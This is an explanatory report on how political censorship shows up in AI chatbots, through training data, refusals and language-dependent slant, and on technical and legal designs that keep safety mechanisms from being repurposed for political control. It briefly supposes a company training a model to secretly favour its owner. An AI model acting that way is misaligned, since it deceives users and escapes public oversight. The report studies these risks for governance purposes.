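A model trained on another model's answers, a process called distillation, may or may not inherit that model's behaviour. *Bilingual Bias* cites the R1 research as evidence that censorship carries over. But Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports a test by the American company CTGT in which a model distilled from DeepSeek V4 Flash did not inherit the original's censorship. CTGT compared answers to 152 pairs of prompts. It tested only one pair of models and had designed the distilled one for financial work, so the result may not hold for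 other distilled models.

### State media in the training data

A government can also influence a foreign model without contacting its developer. In some languages, state-controlled outlets write a lot of the web text that models learn from. The best evidence that this changes models' answers is *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues, which *Nature* published in May 2026. The paper combines six studies, five of which form a case study of China.

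The researchers first searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64 percent, matched news that the state had scripted or curated. That was 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the match rate reached 24 percent. Commercial models could complete distinctive phrases from this news 3 to 10 percent of the time, which suggests they had trained on it.

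The researchers then trained Meta's Llama-2-13b model further on state-coordinated news. With as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80 percent of its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. In an example from Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, written by the same researchers, the original model called China autocratic and the retrained one called it a democracy.

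The experiment is the strongest part of the work because the researchers controlled what text they added. But it probably exaggerates the effect in commercial models, because the text a model reads last tends to influence it more than earlier text.

As expected, commercial models give more favourable answers about China in Chinese. Nine people compared pairs of answers without knowing which language each had come from, and rated the Chinese-language one as more favourable in 75.3 percent of comparisons. The difference can be subtle. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that when asked whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered in English that it is not generally considered one, and in Chinese that this depends on the definition.

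The last study covered 37 countries, each with a dominant language. Where the press was less free, models gave answers more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. The difference was small where the press was freer. This is only a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways. But it fits the experiment, and the researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the test in 38 countries with the newer GPT-5.5. They have no evidence that any government caused it on purpose.

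The effect could be larger in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state-media articles, finds that such articles make up as much as 17.8 percent of Uyghur web data. A model may therefore have learned much of its Uyghur from media controlled by the Chinese government, which detains Uyghurs.

### What a refusal can prove

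One refusal proves very little, because the same model may answer the same question a minute later, so it helps to repeat the question. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer about Xi and none of the five about Trump. If five refusals were distributed at random among those ten requests, all five would be about Xi only 1 time in 252. Gemini 3 Pro refused three of the five requests about Xi and none about Trump. Three refusals distributed at random would all be about Xi 1 time in 12, so this result needs more repeats before anyone can conclude much from it.

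Some apparent censorship is ordinary caution or ignorance. Naseh and colleagues checked an older set of 1,156 prompts about topics sensitive in China and found that an American model, OpenAI's o3-mini-high, refused about 83 percent of them. Many of the prompts were requests for something harmful. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) points out that a model may "refuse" to discuss a politician simply because it has no information about the person.

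| Possible cause | What would point to it | What tests have found |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Repeats of one request give mixed results | Explains some single refusals, but not the large gaps |
| Company caution | The model also refuses similar requests about other countries | GPT-5.2 refused about equally for open and restrictive states |
| Training data | Answers change with the language, even in models made elsewhere | American models favour Beijing more in Chinese |
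| Legal mandate | Refusals rise after a rule takes effect, or differ between domestic and foreign versions | ChatGLM, released before China's 2023 rules, refused least of four Chinese models |

Liu and colleagues come closest to ruling out general caution as the reason for the refusals. They changed only the names of the cities and the government between prompts. The four Chinese models refused 86 percent of requests set in China, 24 percent of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5 percent of those set in an invented place. But four American models also showed a gap, though a smaller one, refusing 23 percent of requests set in China and none set in the foreign democracy. Chinese law doesn't bind American developers as it binds Chinese ones, so such a gap alone can't prove that a legal mandate is behind it.

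Earlier research found that China's social media censors try harder to stop people organising than to stop criticism. The Chinese models similarly refused 60 percent of requests to help organise people and 33 percent of requests that only expressed an opinion. They even refused 54 percent of requests to organise in support of the government. The American models again showed a weaker version of the pattern.

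The evidence that legal requirements cause the refusals is therefore circumstantial, though fairly good. Pan and Xu found that Chinese and foreign models differed much less on 30 less sensitive questions, which counts against technical weakness as the main cause. Switching between Chinese and English also mattered less than who had made the model, so the language of the training data can't explain everything. ChatGLM's low refusal rate fits the timing of China's rules, but the model also came out of a university, which may have made it more open. The companies' keyword lists and test questions could settle much of this, but they are not public.

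Newer models have improved more on refusal than on slant. The Future of Free Speech found that models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI engaged with a wider range of views than in 2024. But Kimi K2 Thinking scored about as high on party talking points in Chinese as a DeepSeek model from six months earlier, and American models still showed the language gap in the 2026 rerun. The large China gap that Liu and colleagues found also appeared in models as recent as Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6.

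### Where the evidence is thin

Most of these tests concern China, and most use only English or Chinese. The Oversight Board covered ten places but asked every question in English, so its results don't show how models answer questions in Thai about the king. Researchers have paid a little attention to Russia. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* found very high refusal rates in Russian for two Russian models, YandexGPT and GigaChat. Researchers have studied slant less than refusal, partly because refusals are easy to recognise, while scoring slant requires someone to decide what a fair answer would contain.

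The biggest gap in the research is how censorship affects users. Pan and Xu expect it to hurt people who know little about politics more than those who ask sensitive questions to test a chatbot. That is plausible, but they studied the chatbots' answers, not what users learned from them. An experiment could randomly assign people to read a chatbot's Chinese or English answer to the same question, with both translated into one language, and check a week later what they believe and whether they looked anything up.

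## Design features that resist political reuse

Testing can reveal a chatbot's political slant only after somebody has introduced it, but engineers and lawmakers can also try to make safety mechanisms hard to repurpose from the start. Their success depends on whom they are trying to stop. A rogue official can use a system but has no authority to change it. After the red health codes in Henan, the authorities punished five officials. An operator can rewrite its own software and policies. A government can also change the law, and few protections last long against one willing to do so in public.

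Safeguards that depend on people following a procedure are weak even against rogue officials. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems that states use for policing, welfare checks, transport and war. American police who search Flock Safety's network of number-plate cameras must enter a reason, but the reason is often too vague to audit. The paper advises developers to assume that governments may repurpose what they build. It examines features that enable abuse and leaves features that prevent it to later research, so its cases are better evidence of which safeguards fail than of which ones work.

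### Collecting less and deleting early

A company can't hand over records it never made. A service that needs to know whether a user is an adult can store "over 18" without keeping the passport scan. This prevents both governments and rogue officials from reusing records of past activity, though it may not stop them from collecting new ones.

Early deletion helps too. A company that checks 100,000 people a month and keeps their ID scans for two years has 2.4 million scans that the police could ask for. If it deletes each scan after a week, it has about 23,000. But a court can suspend deletion, as happened to OpenAI in 2025, and a new law can require a company to start collecting data.

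Keeping fewer records also loses evidence that is useful for safety. A cloud provider that keeps no customer records can't tell that five small accounts are splitting one large training run. A chatbot company that deletes everything can't review a suspect's earlier conversations. Keeping only flagged material for a short time reduces this loss, but whoever decides what to flag also decides whose records are kept.

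### Proving a fact without giving a name

Services sometimes need proof of a fact about a user, such as age, without knowing who the user is. Blind signatures, which the cryptographer David Chaum invented in the early 1980s, can provide that proof. For example, an agency could keep a signing key that it uses only for adults.

1. The user's software picks a random number as a token and disguises it with a second random number.
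2. The agency checks the user's ID and signs the disguised token.
3. The software removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original token.
4. The user gives the token and signature to a chatbot company, which checks them with the agency's public key.

In an example with small numbers, each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 33. The agency signs a number by raising it to the power 7, an exponent it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power 3.

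- The token is 5 and the disguise is 2, so the software sends 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7.
- The agency signs 7 and gets 7⁷, which leaves 28.
- The software divides 28 by the disguise and gets 14.
- The company checks that 14³ = 2,744 leaves 5, the token.

The agency saw 7 and 28, and the company saw 5 and 14. They can't match the two visits even by comparing files, because every other token also has a disguise that would connect it to the agency's 7. Real keys have hundreds of digits, so nobody can work out the secret power.

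Zero-knowledge proofs are more flexible. A user could prove with an existing digital passport that they are old enough, without revealing their birth date or name. The anonymous photo-signing methods that Paquin compares use the same ideas. The most important protection against political control is that the issuer of a credential can't recognise its holder, because the issuer is often the state, as with China's online identity number.

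These proofs protect users from the operator and, for past visits, from the government. They don't hide a user's internet address or a name the user types into the chat. They also make it harder to exclude dangerous people, because someone whose account the company closes can return with a fresh token. The agency can limit each person to one token a month, but people may still lend or sell them. The method suits yes-or-no facts, but whether a company director's links to a foreign army are suspicious is a judgement, so an investigator would still have to see the file.

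### Several keys for one change

One way to prevent a change of rules is to require several parties to approve it. The most detailed proposal concerns AI chips. In the design that *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes, each AI chip shares a tamper-proof case with a second processor, which checks what goes in and out. The second processor could simply help owners prove things about their work, or it could enforce rules. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest how several states could share control of those rules:

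- The factory stores the public keys of a few approvers, probably major states or blocs, in each device.
- The device accepts new rules only if every approver has signed them.
- Each set of rules expires, for example after three months.
- If the approvers can't agree on a replacement, a majority can extend the current rules.

Requiring approval from several independent parties makes it harder to impose a politically motivated rule. If each of three approvers has a 20 percent chance of giving in to pressure for such a rule, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all three give in is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. Three agencies under one president would offer much less protection, because the president could pressure all of them. The Clipper chip's keys, for instance, were split between two holders, but both were part of the US government.

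Majority voting protects a country less than a veto does. If 7 votes out of 10 can change the rules, a country needs 4 votes to block a change. Aarne and Petrie warn that if a country can't block changes, its rivals could band together to slow down the type of chip it mainly uses.

However, a veto reduces safety because it delays new rules and effectively lets the approver least worried about a danger decide how much of it everyone accepts. Approvers could also threaten to let the rules lapse, so the design lets a majority extend them. But that majority could agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres.

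Expiry can also work against the user, because in the basic design a chip locks when its rules expire, whereas the expiry of a legal power takes that power away from the government. Aarne and Petrie would like the chip to fall back on a minimum that nobody can take away, such as any computation on a small enough cluster. They compare this to a bill of rights and admit that early versions probably couldn't include it. A design that protects users also needs to require many signatures to restrict a chip but only one to permit its use. For licences to run a chip, Aarne and Petrie suggest letting any one of several states grant one, so that a user is cut off only if every state refuses.

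Most of this hardware doesn't exist yet. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms and puts counting operations on the chip among those that still need basic development. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to 4 years, with another 4 years before enough chips have the feature. Chips do have room for added security circuits. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small ones across each chip. By Ansari's figures, 10,000 circuits of 40,000 transistors each would use only 0.5 percent of an H100's transistors.

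*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips would keep running for years with few or no such guarantees, and that the plan depends on Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC. A government with enough influence over those companies could ask for a design with fewer keys.

Two-person approval is much easier to introduce in a chatbot company. It would stop a lone employee from slipping an instruction into a system prompt, but it wouldn't stop an owner who can order both approvers to sign.

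### A public log that nobody can quietly rewrite

A tamper-evident log makes changes visible. Each entry contains the hash of the new policy and the hash of the previous entry:

hash of entry *n* = H(new policy, hash of entry *n* − 1)

In a log where each hash depends on the one before it, if an operator alters an old entry, every later hash changes, and anyone who saved the latest hash will notice. Large logs arrange the hashes in a tree, and checking one entry among a million takes about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. Web browsers already rely on public logs like this to catch false website certificates, such as those hackers obtained from DigiNotar.

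For a chatbot, the log could record every change to the system prompt and the filter's policy. It would have preserved the outdated instructions that xAI ran for 16 hours, and the independent auditors that Ball and Hackemann call for could check it. Outsiders would have to compare copies to confirm that the operator shows everyone the same log. They would also need evidence, from an audit or from the hardware, that the running filter uses the logged policy.

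A log of rule changes makes secret pressure on an operator harder to hide, though it doesn't prevent the changes. It does little against a government that passes its censorship law openly or forbids the operator to publish. Publishing a weapons filter's full policy would also help people get around the filter. An operator can limit that harm by publishing a hash of the policy immediately, showing the text to auditors, and releasing it to everyone some months later.

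### Functions that no update can widen

Manufacturers can build a function into hardware so that nobody can rewrite it later. If the circuit used to verify a chip's location can only sign a random number, no update can make it read a customer's work. This protects against the operator and even against a new government, but only on chips already sold, because the next generation can have a different design.

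*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes an alarm that wipes a chip's secrets when somebody opens the case. The alarm is separate from the programmable processor so that nobody can set it off remotely.

The drawback of making a function permanent is that its bugs can't be fixed. Aarne and Petrie describe a compromise, a ratchet that lets new rules become more permissive but never stricter. In the simplest version, owners can decline any update. But they could then decline security fixes too, and the approvers couldn't respond to a danger they discovered later. Output filters are especially hard to lock in this way because the attacks they have to stop keep changing.

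### Tools for courts and citizens

People outside the system also need ways to resist. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, an Oxford-led paper by Barez, Friend and colleagues, proposes research on three kinds of safeguard: privacy methods, reliable explanations and tools for individuals.

Their main privacy method, differential privacy, adds random noise to a result so that it barely depends on any one person's data:

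P(result with your record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without your record)

Under differential privacy with ε set to 0.1, adding or removing one person's record makes any given result at most about 11 percent more likely. This suits a count of how many users asked about explosives, but it can't protect a list of named customers, because the purpose of the list is to identify people.

Reliable explanations would give judges evidence about how a system decides. A developer might guarantee, for example, that a person's religion can't change a risk score by more than a set amount. A similar guarantee could limit how much mentioning the president changes a filter's result. But causal explanations depend on assumptions that nobody can fully test, and officials may disclose only the parts that look good.

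Tools for individuals include software that alters a face in a photograph so that recognition systems fail. Barez and colleagues expect an arms race, and they worry that platforms will ban such tools and that disadvantaged people will benefit least. They argue that repression takes more resources when people have even partial protection, citing the encryption program PGP and the anonymity network Tor. That argument is stronger than their case for privacy methods inside state systems, because a government intent on surveillance is unlikely to use them. They themselves say that public bodies almost never enable safeguards by default.

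### What legal limits can do

Legal limits can cover matters that engineers can't easily build into a machine, such as an official's reasons for wanting a file.

| Limit | Route it blocks | Whom it stops | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose limit | Reuse of records | Officials and operators, if courts enforce it | Police may lose useful leads |
| Warrant | Reuse of records | Officials who can't convince a judge | Delay in an emergency |
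| Independent appeal | Change of rules, pressure on the operator | An agency that overreaches | A dangerous service may run while judges decide |
| Published criteria | Change of rules | Officials who invent reasons case by case | Evaders can read them too |
| Expiry date | Change of rules | A later government that can't win a vote to renew | A useful power may lapse |
| Separate bodies for rules and data | Change of rules, reuse of records | A single captured agency | Slower responses |

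Expiry dates sometimes work. Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which the National Security Agency had used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, lapsed in March 2020 when Congress failed to renew it. But by then it had been renewed several times and had lasted more than 18 years.

Criteria help most when officials set them before a system starts. Amsterdam dropped SlimmeCheck, a program for detecting welfare fraud, after it did worse than the existing method in tests. Of the six systems Sania and colleagues studied, SlimmeCheck was the only one officials formally dismantled.

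Since 2005 Germany has charged lorries an electronic motorway toll, which produces records of where they drive. The toll law, as quoted in a legal analysis for the Bundestag, the German parliament, allows this data to be used only for the toll and bans handing it over or seizing it under any other law. This limit held for many years, and an ordinary court order was not enough to obtain the data.

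The limit came under pressure after a murder in Kassel. *Big Brother auf der Autobahn darf nicht Realität werden*, by the civil liberties group Humanistische Union, describes calls to give the police toll data. The group's *Bundesregierung will den gläsernen Autofahrer* reports that an interior minister planned a bill to lift the limit. *Mautdaten* (2017), from the FDP, a party that opposed the change, reported that justice ministers were still arguing about it in June 2017, so the limit had lasted at least 12 years. Parliament could have removed it with an ordinary law, but the original promise gave opponents of the change a strong argument. But the limit also denied the police data that might have helped to find a killer.

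A US limit on sharing tax records failed at first. After the Watergate scandal, Congress restricted what the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) may share with other agencies. An agency investigating a non-tax crime can get a taxpayer's address only if it supplies one itself, and only for staff "personally and directly engaged" in the case. In 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026), the IRS found about 90 percent of the addresses it disclosed by matching a name and taxpayer number. The IRS accepted any five- or nine-digit number in place of the address ICE should have supplied.

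The IRS disclosed 47,289 addresses to a single ICE employee before a judge blocked the disclosure procedure in November 2025. An appeals court upheld the block in September 2026, finding that the procedure "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review" (Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*). Another federal court barred ICE from using the addresses it had received. The same procedure would work for a list of protesters, though immigration enforcement isn't political control in itself.

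The courts objected to some of the sharing, but an appeals court had found in February 2026 that the underlying agreement between the agencies was probably lawful. The German law bans every other use, while the American one allows some uses on strict conditions, which the IRS bypassed with an automated process. Software that rejected any request lacking a street address or a named investigator would have enforced part of the law before the IRS released any data.

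### Apple's plan to scan photographs

In August 2021 Apple announced that it would look for known images of child sexual abuse among photos that users uploaded to its iCloud service. Apple (2021) describes the process:

1. Child safety organisations supply hashes of known images. Unlike the hashes in a log, these stay the same if somebody crops or resizes the picture.
2. Apple puts an encrypted list of the hashes in the operating system of every phone.
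3. The phone compares each photo on its way to iCloud with the list and attaches an encrypted result that the phone itself can't read.
4. Apple's servers can decrypt the matching results only after an account passes a threshold, initially 30 matches.
5. A second hash and then a human reviewer check the matches. If the reviewer confirms them, Apple closes the account and reports it.

Apple found three false matches in a test on 100 million harmless photos. When it set the threshold at 30 matches, it assumed a much higher error rate of one in a million. At that rate, if the errors were independent, a user would need nearly 6 million photos before the chance of 30 false matches reached one in a trillion.

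The main objection was that the list could be changed deliberately. The blog Educated Guesswork recounts that civil liberties groups feared governments would force Apple to add other images. New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple's Concerning Privacy Changes* reports that more than 90 organisations urged Apple to drop the plan. A low error rate would not prevent this misuse, since a system that reliably finds abuse images would find banned cartoons just as reliably if they were added to the list. The threshold would protect someone who saved one cartoon, but it might not protect an activist who saved many.

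Apple responded within days. ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism* reports that Apple would now use only hashes supplied from several countries, and that it made the threshold public. Apple also promised to publish a hash of the whole list, so users could check that their phones had the same list as everyone else's, and to let outside auditors confirm how it had made the list. It said it would refuse any government's request to add other images.

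Some of these safeguards were much stronger than others. The encryption was a technical barrier that kept Apple's servers from reading any match below the threshold, even if its managers wanted to. The two-country rule was a policy that auditors could check, but two cooperating governments might have satisfied it by putting the same image on both countries' lists. A human reviewer would still have had to approve the match. The refusal to add other images was only a promise. Apple could also have released new software that changed the threshold or scanned photos that never went to iCloud.

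The plan would therefore have resisted a rogue official at a child safety organisation quite well, and a secret government request fairly well. It offered little protection against a country that passed a law and threatened to ban iPhones, because although Apple could refuse to comply, the design did not prevent it from complying.

Apple postponed its plan to scan iCloud photos for child abuse images in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. The following year it explained that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance. Critics had warned that governments could have political images added to the list of banned images. No government is known to have done this, although other companies had compared uploads with such lists for years. The technique did spread to terrorist content. In 2016, after pressure from European governments, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter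 and YouTube announced a shared list of hashes for identifying it.

Dropping the plan left children less protected. In 2023 Apple reported 267 cases of suspected abuse material worldwide, while Google reported more than 1.4 million. Google runs different services, so the gap doesn't show how many cases the plan would have found, but some of the cases Apple missed surely involved real victims.

When Apple abandoned the plan, it also began to offer optional encryption for iCloud photos that Apple can't undo. In February 2025, after the British government reportedly ordered it to provide access to encrypted data, Apple stopped offering this option to new users in Britain. The encryption didn't stop the government from weakening users' privacy, but people could see that they had lost something, whereas Apple could have broken a promise without anyone noticing.

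### The five mechanisms against these features

| | Collecting less | Private proofs | Several approvers | Public log | Fixed function | Most useful legal limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Keep the result, not the ID scan | Good for age, poor for company ownership | To reveal a user's name | Number of requests for names | Poor, since risk lists change | Warrant |
| Registers | Ask only for total compute and contacts | Could show that a run is below the threshold | To lower the threshold | Every criterion and refusal | Little use | Published criteria and appeal |
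| Location checks | Keep the region, not a history | Chip proves it is in a permitted area | To add powers to limit or disable | Changes to permitted places | Good | Purpose limit |
| Output filters | Delete harmless conversations | Little use | To add a forbidden subject | Good for policies and system prompts | Poor, since attacks change | Independent appeal |
| Content provenance | Leave names out by default | Good for hiding the signer | To remove somebody from the trusted list | Changes to the trusted list | Partly, for signing in cameras | Ban on compulsory names |

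Technical features help most with location checks and provenance, which serve narrow purposes. Filters need frequent changes, so the realistic aim is to make each change visible and open to challenge. Preventing political misuse of a register depends mainly on law, because the worst misuse, refusing a permit, is an official decision rather than a data leak.

None of these features does much to prevent copying, and openness can make it easier. Outsiders can trust a multi-party chip only if they can inspect its design, but a government that can inspect the design can also build a version with a single key.

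### Other providers and downloadable models

Users who distrust a mechanism may be able to switch to another provider. Competition helps against a single operator, but not against a law that binds every provider in the country. Rival services may also depend on the same supplier, such as an identity-checking firm or a chipmaker.

Competition also lets governments choose more compliant companies, as in the Anthropic dispute. Having many operators doesn't guarantee accountability either. Sania and colleagues found that responsibility for Flock's cameras was divided so widely among the company, the police and local customers that nobody was clearly accountable for misuse.

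A downloaded model offers stronger protection because it blocks rule changes, reuse of records and pressure on an operator. Nobody else can change the copy on a user's own computer, read the user's questions or close the account. Barez and colleagues note that capable models now run on consumer hardware, though most AI systems in use still run in the cloud. A downloaded model still keeps whatever slant its developer trained into it, as DeepSeek-R1 showed.

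Releasing a model's weights creates safety risks because anyone can remove its refusals, and the developer can't recall the model or see who is misusing it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting access to models may itself undermine safety, and it treats safeguards in chips as one layer of protection among several. Chip safeguards may work for large data centres, but small downloadable models also run on ordinary computers that wouldn't have them.

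The danger of leaving a model unrestricted depends heavily on what it can do. A modest model can explain the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, translate a banned article or draft a petition without being able to design a virus. Governments could therefore leave smaller models freely available and keep stricter controls for the few that might help somebody cause mass deaths. As small models improve, somebody will have to keep testing them to see whether they need the stricter controls too.

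*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that a developer could send a powerful model, in encrypted form, to special chips that another party owns. The owner could use the model privately and the developer couldn't revoke that access, but the owner couldn't copy the model or remove its safeguards. A foreign government could use this to protect itself from being cut off, but an individual critic would have to trust whoever owned the chips.

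### Mechanisms better left unbuilt

If a safeguard can fail, the safest choice may be not to build the mechanism at all. Barez and colleagues accept that some uses of AI may deserve a ban, and they defend technical safeguards for cases where a ban isn't politically feasible. Moscow's metro shows the risk of building a system first and limiting it later. The city introduced its face recognition system, Sfera, as a convenient way to pay. By 2022, according to Sania and colleagues, the police had used it to detain 141 people over protests. Russia's law on biometric data exempts the security services, so it didn't limit the users it most needed to restrain.

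Aarne and Petrie answer that governments will impose some form of oversight anyway if they come to see AI as comparable to nuclear weapons, and that the proposed chips could make that oversight more private. This is plausible only if the chips replace more intrusive oversight, and a government could easily install them and keep demanding the customer files. Aarne and Petrie also concede that a global system for controlling compute would give the governments in charge significant power that they could abuse.

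Weak oversight can also concentrate power. To abuse power today, a ruler or a company's owner needs the cooperation of many people, some of whom may refuse or talk to reporters. AI that could do their work would remove that check. A company could also train a model to favour the company's owner, and without audits or registers the public might never find out. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* raises the possibility that AI could speed up its own development and give one state an enormous lead.

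Much of the disagreement over a safety mechanism goes away once it is clear who is being monitored. A register of the largest training runs covers perhaps a few dozen powerful organisations, while an identity check on every chatbot user covers the general public. The danger that AI will concentrate power is a good reason to keep such a register, but hardly a reason to link ordinary people's names to their questions.

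The state can itself be one of those powerful organisations, and it usually runs the register. A president who wanted control of AI could use safety rules to force developers to cooperate while exempting the military and the police. To prevent this, oversight must cover the government's own models, and someone the president can't dismiss must have access to the files.
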